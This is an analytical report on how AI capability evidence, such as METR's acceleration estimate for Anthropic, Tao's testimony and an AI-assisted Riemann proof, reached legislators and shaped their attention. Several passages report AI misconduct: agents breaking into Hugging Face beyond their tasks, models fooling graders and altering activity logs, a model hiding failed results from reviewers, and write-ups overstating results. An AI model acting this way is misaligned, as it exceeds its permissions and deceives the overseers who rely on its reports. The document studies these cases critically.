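Kokotajlo said that at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, "almost all the code is written by AIs". This was accurate for Anthropic, which reported in a securities filing the following month that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). For OpenAI, Kokotajlo quoted a researcher there, Dan Selsam, who had written that he barely looked at raw code anymore, but this is one person's experience.

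Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic had reported earlier in the year that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research. People may write code they would once have skipped because it took too long, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa calculated that if the lines were as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone would have at least doubled a researcher's output. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

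The share of research that AI leads is a better measure of Kokotajlo's wider point. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This supports his statement that companies were starting to hand over more than coding, but people still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Kokotajlo told the senators that the "Swarm" that attacked Hugging Face was "about a thousand strong". That fits the count of 17,000 actions, which would be about 17 per agent. He also said the agents "knew" they were acting outside their assigned tasks. The evidence is presumably the text in which they reasoned about their work. Such text can show that an agent wrote down the limits before it broke them, but a model's account of its own behaviour is not always reliable, as with ChatGPT's explanation of Blumenthal's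 speech in 2023.

His most useful point about testing got less emphasis. The agents had apparently received some training to behave as intended and had "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations", which test for that behavior. If so, good results on a safety test failed to predict what the agents would do outside it. That counts against treating a pass as proof of safety, though one failure doesn't show that the tests are useless.

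Kokotajlo also claimed that AI was "rapidly becoming superhuman at hacking". His examples were of AI trying to fool grading systems and altering records of its activity. These show misbehaviour, but not that AI hacks better than the best people. Epoch AI's review of Mythos would have better supported "rapidly", though not "superhuman".

Kokotajlo then forecast that companies might automate the whole research process "any year now", with about a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He called this a personal guess and said the timing was unclear, so he was more careful than Clark, who had told a House committee in 2025 that powerful AI "arrives" by early 2027. However, nobody can prove a single 50% forecast wrong, because it is consistent with either outcome. Only a long series of such forecasts would show whether Kokotajlo's probabilities are accurate.

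His prediction of future swarms "hundreds of times larger" depends on that forecast, but what he said about the thousand agents does not. A senator could accept everything he said about 2026 and still think full automation was decades away.

### METR's estimate of research speed

Five weeks later, senators could have read stronger evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures.

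| What METR compared | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The index is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI design that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. "Twice as fast" therefore describes benchmark scores rather than research. The scale helps when models reach the top of individual tests, but METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated and that the link between these scores and wider ability was uncertain.

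METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic moved at twice its old speed, it would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so the result does not prove that Kokotajlo's forecast is coming true. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

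Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. It had also withheld its biology scores in 2023, for a different reason, but this time outsiders had seen the evidence and could disclose that it had been withheld. METR took no payment for the assessment. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

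The redactions make the conclusion harder to trust, but it may not be exaggerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR was implying that its private evidence was stronger than what it could publish. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### When official figures were too low

Anthropic's public statements had lagged behind the evidence. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's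 indicators.

The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "not yet" suggests the figure was well below 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. This is the same kind of problem as a score "approaching the 90th percentile" becoming "the top 10%", except that Anthropic's wording made the result sound smaller.

The figure mattered because Anthropic has a safety threshold for research acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.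 In May, METR (2026) had also found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey's sample size and wording.

Officials who follow only public models can also miss an acceleration in progress. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included, which raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

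Liam Byrne soon used METR's assessment when MPs questioned Burnham on November 30, saying that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence "about how it is using AI to keep AI safe". He was right about the redactions, but METR had studied how AI speeds up the development of more capable models, not how it is used for safety. The mistake matters because safety research is the use of AI that people worried about acceleration would most like to see. In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham does not correct him and describes his own conversations with AI companies.

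### Tao's division between checkable and uncheckable work

On December 1, the mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a House Science subcommittee three pages of written testimony. In *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (2026), he compared AI's effect on his field to a new Industrial Revolution and wrote that AI agents had solved many long-standing open problems, "often with minimal domain expertise required by the humans running them".

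Tao named no problems and gave no references, but the evidence supports him. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most and found that 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. A fixed list is much better evidence than a collection of successes because it includes the problems that AI did not solve.

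The most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, fits Tao's remark about expertise less well, because Levent Alpöge, who obtained it with Claude, is a mathematician. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Tao's "often" allows for this exception, but a legislator who dropped the word would conclude that anyone could have obtained the proof.

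Tao mainly argued in his testimony that AI excels where people can "rapidly and reliably check" whether a task was completed correctly. When the work is subjective or involves messy real-world data, AI "may take dangerous shortcuts when used blindly". He wrote that AI tools had gamed the measures used to reward them and had misinterpreted or even falsified data. He acknowledged that people do this too, but said that safeguards designed to catch human fraud and error may not be adequate for a highly capable model.

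Tao also warned that with AI "the answers flood in first" and understanding follows later, if at all, whereas people used to need a deep understanding of a problem before they could solve it. He saw a related danger in students using AI for their assignments and never developing their own intuition. His remedies included testing and regulating new models, training far more people to explain and audit AI, and restoring Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

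Epoch AI's experiment *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on October 7, 2026, is a useful test of Tao's division. Researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

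The overstated write-ups are the kind of shortcut Tao described. His distinction explains the failure itself less well, because anyone can check a training method by training a model with it and measuring the improvement. But each check takes time and money, while a proof checker can reject a wrong step almost at once, so "rapidly" may be as important as "reliably" in Tao's sentence. Designing a training method may also be harder for these models than mathematics, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

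Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. This is an old problem in testing AI, and it gets worse as models are trained on more recent material.

Epoch AI's result and METR's are compatible because Epoch AI measured independent research and METR measured assisted research. A model that cannot invent a good training method alone can still write the code for one, run the experiments and save a researcher weeks. People arguing for urgent regulation will tend to cite METR, while those arguing for patience will tend to cite Epoch AI.

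### What a checked proof settles

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function equals zero only at points on a single line. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

Lean's core program, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps or from a short list of basic assumptions. People can therefore know that the proof is right without reading all 17 million lines, as long as they confirm that the kernel accepted it, that nobody added an extra assumption, and that the final formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. That statement takes only a few lines, which mathematicians can read. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Michael Rubinstein's separate computer checks, which confirmed this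 result and a more general one.

Most objections to benchmark scores therefore don't apply to a new proof. It doesn't depend on a comparison group, since no human had proved the result. It doesn't need graders who might be too generous, as the markers of GPT-4's bar exam essays may have been. Claude can't have memorised the proof from its training data, because nobody had published one. The number of attempts also matters less, because mathematicians can use Lean to reject any number of failed proofs, whereas the version of o1 that reached a gold-level olympiad score with 10,000 submissions per problem relied on the contest's judges to pick out its correct programs.

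But Lean checks only whether the proof is correct, so the result would have been the same if Alpöge had written every line by hand. The public relies on his and Anthropic's account of how much of the work was Claude's, just as it relies on developers' accounts of their models' training data. The proof also doesn't show how much it cost to produce, how often Claude fails on problems of similar difficulty, or whether Claude could do equally well in a field without a proof checker.

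Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a much broader conclusion from the result. Two days after the announcement, he wrote that developing the atomic bomb was "homework" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, and that the remaining challenge for AI was practical know-how, not intelligence, according to The Korea Daily. The proof is excellent evidence that AI can now do mathematics that the best mathematicians had been unable to do since 1859. Wang's broader claim has the same weakness as the claim that GPQA measures general reasoning, but it rests on a far stronger result.

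Length illustrates Tao's point about understanding. A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read 17 million lines. But five days after the announcement, a version of only 76,000 lines appeared, which would take about 21 hours at the same speed. Someone could read the shorter version without understanding it, but the gap that worried Tao can evidently shrink quickly for some results.

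### The evidence behind Burnham's warning

The day before Tao's testimony, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He read out two passages from a letter by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. In the first, the institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", but that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". In the second, it wrote that it believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it called this "highly uncertain" too.

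Burnham read these qualifiers aloud, and in doing so did better than most of the legislators who had summarised evidence since 2023. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the official account published that afternoon, omits them. It keeps some doubt in one paragraph, which reports that "it looks like we could be approaching" AI development with little or no human involvement, but further down it quotes Burnham as saying that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

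The same account's description of progress as "much faster than anyone expected" is too strong. Mowshowitz had written three weeks earlier that he was not surprised by METR's findings, though he was surprised that so many other people were.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes some of the institute's evidence. It included Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research in August. OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI the company uses, not how much research the AI produces. Anthropic's figure was three months old when Burnham spoke in November. It may well have understated AI's share by then, since that share had risen from under 1% in the six months before August.

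The institute also did its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers. The model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. It suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs. This figure supports Kokotajlo's warning in September that behaviour in tests would soon reveal little about behaviour elsewhere. It also makes the other results harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than usual.

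Burnham left out some reassuring context. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, said that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. It also gave reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

His only statistic was that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise could reflect victims becoming quicker to suspect AI. Six days earlier, the centre had said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This evidence supports spending on ordinary defences, which Burnham also announced, more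 directly than it supports a warning about AI that builds itself.

Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Like von der Leyen in 2025, he relied partly on company leaders, but he also had a government institute that could test their models.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. Brinsa reports that Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. His detailed proposals followed in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training runs. He opposed a general pause.

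The proposal that relies most on evidence of research acceleration would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in four to six months, so the wait could delay more progress than its length suggests. But a company could continue its research with older models during the wait, and if AI contributes little to that research, the wait would have little effect.

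Someone would also have to decide when a model is "much stronger". Ordinary benchmarks do this poorly once every model scores above 90%. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on a limit using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text, but like the EU's computation threshold, it does not show whether a model can hack a bank or help a novice grow a virus.

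Industry analysts told The Korea Daily that technology leaders were partly trying to deflect criticism and get ahead of regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Kokotajlo had told senators that if companies really slowed down, the trendlines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards, which gave senators a way to test such suspicions. The evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's report included some of the measurements that would show this change at the company.

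## Whether the claims raised policymakers' attention

Witnesses cite test results partly to persuade legislators that AI deserves their time. Policy salience is the attention policymakers give an issue relative to other issues. Debate about AI counts as attention even if no law passes, and so does a speech that dismisses AI's risks.

Researchers estimate policymakers' attention to an issue by counting hearings, witnesses, bills or mentions in debates, and by surveying officials. These measures can give different results. A hearing is a stronger sign of interest than a bill because it takes up a committee's time, whereas a sponsor can introduce a bill with little effort. Surveys can show what officials think, but they also prompt officials to give opinions on subjects they might otherwise have ignored.

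### What the counts show

*Policy and Governance* (Stanford HAI, 2026) counts witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for bills in Congress and the states. *Policy and Governance* (Stanford HAI, 2025) counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries, and *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyses 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments.

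| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023), 102 (2025) |
| AI-related bills proposed in Congress | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) |
| AI-related bills introduced in US states | about 35 (2022) | 191 (2023) |
| Mentions of AI in proceedings, 75 countries | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) |
| AI's share of speeches, 33 parliaments | 1.06% (2023) | 1.70% (2026) |

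(The state figure for 2022 is worked out from a reported increase of 440%.)

Policymakers' attention to AI clearly rose, but the size of the rise depends on the measure. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of witnesses increased sevenfold, state bills more than fivefold and federal bills only twofold. The share of speeches about AI best fits the definition of salience because it compares AI with everything else members talked about. That share rose from one speech in 94 in 2023 to about one in 59 by 2026.

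Congress had also noticed AI before ChatGPT. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), 173 pieces of legislation in the Congress of 2019 and 2020 focused on or mentioned AI, and mentions in legislation and official reports more than tripled from the previous Congress. That is about 87 a year, almost the same as the 88 bills in 2022. If the two sources count in similar ways, interest had levelled off before it doubled in 2023.

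The number of laws passed can be a poor guide to policymakers' attention. Stanford HAI counts six AI-related laws passed in Britain between 2016 and 2025, even though Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. In the United States, R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that legislators, mostly in the states, introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025. States enacted 150 in the whole year, by a narrower count that includes only laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence".

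US agencies issued 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, compared with one in 2016. This count does not show whether policy became stricter or looser, since it includes a presidential order telling agencies to suspend or rescind actions that hindered AI development.

### Attention to what?

The totals combine different reasons a legislator may be interested in AI, such as what it can do, whether another country will profit from it first, or whether it could cause a catastrophe. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses into twelve subjects. General AI governance had the most witnesses between 2017 and 2025 (113), followed by national security and defence (74). None of the twelve is specifically about AI's capabilities or catastrophic risk, so a witness warning of human extinction could be counted under the same subject as one discussing audits.

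Studies of how people talk about AI have rarely used capability as a category either. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden after ChatGPT, classified articles by whether they emphasised short-term risks, long-term risks or no risk, so an article about a bar exam score could fit any of the three.

The limited evidence suggests that economic uses of AI often get more attention than its dangers. Chueri and Törnberg studied the policies members proposed when speaking about AI and work. Enabling and investing in AI made up 55.2% of the mentions, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for workers 2.3%. Governing parties were more likely than the opposition to describe AI as an opportunity. These figures cover only debates about work, where members would be unlikely to say much about dangers such as pandemics.

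R Street, which favours light regulation and welcomed the change, describes a shift in the US Congress from a "fear-based" debate in 2023 to one dominated by the race with China in 2025. The hearings support this description. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, members discussed licensing AI companies. Two years later, Ted Cruz called a hearing on "Winning the AI Race".

Models became far more capable between the two hearings, but legislators' concern about catastrophic risk did not grow, so capability evidence alone did not determine what they worried about. There had also been an election, and President Trump had repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety as soon as he took office. The total number of witnesses stayed high, so what Congress wanted to know about AI changed more than how much it cared.

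### Why attention comes in bursts

Legislators have far more problems than time, so they ignore most of them most of the time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) argued that political attention therefore moves in bursts. An issue can stay quiet for years while the underlying problem grows, then take over the agenda when something makes it hard to ignore. Political scientists call a striking event that does this a focusing event. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argued that attention leads to action when a recognised problem, a ready-made proposal and a favourable political mood come together.

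If this is right, rising benchmark scores should have little effect by themselves. The best scores on GPQA more than doubled in about three years, but the increase never forced senators to respond at a particular time. Policymakers find it much harder to put off responding to a chatbot that millions of people start using in the same winter, or to a break-in at a well-known company.

Capability claims are more likely to have caused the rise in attention if attention increased after the claims, if legislators cite them when explaining their interest, and if attention grew most in the countries or on the topics where the claims were most prominent. The strongest evidence would be an experiment in which officials randomly chosen to receive a capability claim paid more attention than officials who did not receive one. Some evidence of each kind exists, but no published study isolates the effect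 of AI test results on legislators' attention.

### What senators said had moved them

At the Senate hearing of May 16, 2023, Josh Hawley said the hearing would have been impossible a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness", according to Hendrix's transcript. He took this as a sign of how rapidly AI was changing, but public awareness can jump when the technology has not. OpenAI had been selling developers access to a language model since 2020, and the change in late 2022 was that anyone could try one for free.

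Other senators gave similar reasons. Richard Blumenthal mentioned the public's fascination with ChatGPT and the homework and articles it could write. Richard Durbin came closest to citing capability evidence. He said experts had suggested to him that AI was a "qualitative" change in technology, but he named no test.

Regret over past inaction also played a part. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to do better on AI. A week before, Durbin's committee had unanimously passed four bills on the online abuse of children, an issue he said had been waiting for almost two decades. A senator could see these delays as a good reason to act early on AI without knowing anything about its exam results.

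In July, Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut and around the country kept using the word "scary" when they talked to him about AI. He told them about possible benefits such as curing diseases, but "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" held their attention, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He also said that the cloned voice he had played in May had "mesmerized and deeply frightened" many people. The recording demonstrated a capability, and it seems to have been effective because people could hear it for themselves.

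The senator added that the witnesses' written testimony had "reinforced" these nightmares, though by his account he already had them. He went on to use the forecast of biological dangers within two years to argue for urgency. His remarks are some of the best evidence that expert claims affected a senator's thinking.

Such remarks give only a partial account of anyone's motives. Opening statements are written for the public, and a senator's staff may have read technical reports that the senator never mentioned. But exam scores are short, easy to understand and easy to use in a speech. If they had persuaded senators, some would probably have said so.

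### Timing, countries and rival causes

GPT-4's exam results came out six days after the House's first AI hearing of 2023, so they cannot explain that hearing, though they may have contributed to later ones. The yearly witness counts, which rose from 18 to 131, are too coarse to settle this. ChatGPT's success, GPT-4, two well-known open letters and the Senate hearings all fell within about eight months, and any of them could have been the main cause of the rise.

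The letters suggest that test results could have reached policymakers indirectly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its letter described AI as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and cited "Sparks of AGI" and OpenAI's technical report. A senator who took notice because of the letter would have been responding partly to test results without having seen any. The statement that scientists and company leaders signed in May was a single sentence about the risk of extinction and cited no test results.

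Comparing countries does little to separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the AI products themselves. Attention rose in dozens of legislatures, so American testimony is unlikely to have been the main cause. But ChatGPT was available in most of those countries, and claims about GPT-4 reached them just as easily through the international press. A better comparison would need a country where people heard the claims but could not use the products, or the reverse.

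The scores of DeepSeek's R1 model clearly helped to cause the House hearing on the company in April 2025. But OpenAI's o1 had earlier achieved much the same scores on maths and programming without causing similar alarm. R1's scores drew Congress's attention because a Chinese company had achieved them.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026 is probably the strongest evidence that capability results influence policymakers, since bank chiefs and senior officials met within days. But a company's refusal to sell its best product is striking even without the test results. If Anthropic had released the model as usual and reported the same hacking results in a table, officials might have taken longer to notice.

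Lobbying may also have drawn policymakers' attention to AI. According to Stanford HAI, industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13% in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. This gave companies more chances to choose which results members heard. But committees choose their witnesses, and a committee already interested in AI would naturally invite the companies that make it. The figures are better evidence that industry influenced what Congress heard than that it created Congress's interest in AI.

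### Did the public lead Congress?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested the idea that legislators follow the public. The study used about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 from members of Congress, which is only about nine a week from the whole of Congress. It applied several time-series models, whose basic idea is roughly this:

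C(t) = a + b × C(t−1) + c × P(t−1) + error

Here C is Congress's attention to AI, P is the public's, and t−1 is the previous period. Congress tends to keep talking about the same topics, and b measures this tendency. If c is above zero, the public's attention in the previous period helps predict Congress's attention in the current one.

Public attention to AI predicted congressional attention, and this was the strongest relationship Schiff tested among the public, the media and Congress. The effect appeared when people discussed AI in general or its economic benefits, but not when they discussed its ethical and social problems.

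This fits Hawley's explanation fairly well, but Schiff acknowledges that prediction does not prove causation. A news story could reach the public first and Congress slightly later without either influencing the other. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release. Schiff cites a study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress, so AI may be unusual.

If policymakers' attention follows the public's, capability claims could still have had an effect through newspaper coverage. The report that GPT-4 had outscored 90% of bar exam takers reached far more people than any hearing.

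### Experiments on officials and the public

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, a field experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, comes closest to a direct test. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed each office a story about AI, expert information about AI, or only background on the think tank. They recorded whether anyone clicked through to further material, registered for a webinar or attended one. Two of the stories, according to the researchers as quoted by the Living Library, were about growing competition between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition.

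Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of 1,000 offices had engaged with the background email, about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with a story.

The result is some evidence that facts about AI can affect legislators. But the expert information was not specifically about test scores, and a click, quite possibly by a staff member, does not show that the information influenced a hearing or a vote.

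Hatz and colleagues surveyed local elected officials in the United States in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% of 524 officials to 74% of 504. That 18-point increase is about six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%.

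The same officials' expectations of AI changed much less. The journal version, *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found no statistically significant change in the effects they expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050. This suggests that ChatGPT did less to change officials' forecasts than to convince them that AI was a matter for government. However, when Hatz and colleagues estimated answers for people who had said they didn't know, in an alternative analysis in the preprint, they found that officials had become significantly more pessimistic about the economy, democracy and misinformation.

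The two surveys used different people, and there was no comparison group that had missed the news about AI. The second survey was also under way during the Senate hearing of May 16 and the extinction statement two weeks later. Hatz and colleagues write that they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT.

Experiments provide good evidence on risk messages, but only on their effect on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

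The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 7% of the scale's range. On a 10-point scale, the effect was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than existential ones.

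Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages worked.

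Members of Congress may also be concerned with problems that a constituent could describe without reading a technical report. At a House roundtable that, according to Newsday, "took a turn toward the existential", James Walkinshaw was worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive government data. William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI to use someone's likeness in pornographic images.

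None of these experiments compared the effect of a benchmark score with that of a story or an incident. Someone could make that comparison by emailing legislative offices, much as the researchers did, and then tracking which members attended hearings or sponsored bills.

### What moved Congress in September 2026

Congress returned from its summer recess on September 14, 2026, to "urgent warnings" that AI could spin out of control, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). By then, members had heard several kinds of evidence, including the hacking results for Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and warnings from people inside the companies. September is therefore a fair test of which kind of evidence moved them, although the events were too close together to separate their effects completely.

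The break-in had been public since July. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. eNCA credits Coxon with setting off the alarm. If so, his resignation had more influence than the break-in, but the delay could also be explained by members being in recess for much of the time since July.

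Members' own statements point to the incident. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

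Bernie Sanders also cited the incident as a reason for calling a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed three speakers: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. No one from the leading AI companies was due to speak. News of the briefing came out only a day after Coxon's resignation, so Sanders may well have been planning it already.

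The letter from Hawley and Blumenthal makes a claim about what AI agents can do, but its evidence is a break-in that happened during an evaluation, not a score. The members noticed what went wrong during the test rather than its results.

Hawley and Blumenthal offer limited evidence of the incident's influence, because they had been calling for AI regulation since 2023 and had introduced this bill in September 2025, long before the break-in. At most, the incident gave them a better argument. This resembles the pattern Kingdon described, in which advocates already have a proposal and wait for a problem that will make others take it up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's call for a special session on AI is somewhat better evidence that concern had spread, because it put her at odds with Mike Johnson, the Speaker and a fellow Republican.

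After the briefing, Tegmark said that concern over AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He has spent years campaigning for more caution, so his impression is weak evidence of what the senators in the room thought.

The same evidence did not sway other politicians. Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Both men gave AI a good deal of attention, but they treated it as a contest with China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a single classified briefing on tests of frontier models, China's access to chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

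The proposals included a bipartisan House bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems and another that would set national rules for advanced models. But the House had four working days left before a recess that would last until after the November elections, and eNCA reported that none of the bills appeared close to becoming law. In July 2023 Hawley had complained that the Senate talked a lot about regulating technology companies, with "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote. He was still asking for a vote three years later, although far more of his colleagues were paying attention by then.

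## Why errors go uncorrected, and proposals for checking claims

Congress paid far more attention to AI after 2022 but did not get much better at checking claims about it. Samuel Hammond did not object when a congressman credited him with a forecast he had just called too aggressive. Altman had likewise let Josh Hawley overstate the findings of a paper on opinion surveys, and Andy Burnham later left an MP's mistake about METR's work uncorrected. Correcting a detail in public can seem rude, and the speaker gains little from it.

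The company best placed to correct an error may also benefit from it. When William Saunders told senators that an OpenAI system had won an olympiad gold medal, the actual result was on OpenAI's website. Correcting him would have meant telling the Senate that the company's model was less impressive than one of its critics believed. Other critics also had little reason to correct him, because a stronger model made their warnings more urgent.

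### Who testifies

The political scientist Kevin Leyden found in the 1990s that the interest groups most likely to testify before Congress were those that could afford their own Washington lobbyists and support staff. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, cites this work in a November 2023 report on expertise in Congress. It also quotes a Republican on the House Science Committee, who said lobbyists have often worked for Congress and so "get it" when members need a particular kind of information. By Stanford HAI's count, industry supplied 37% of the witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress that began in 2025, which fits this pattern.

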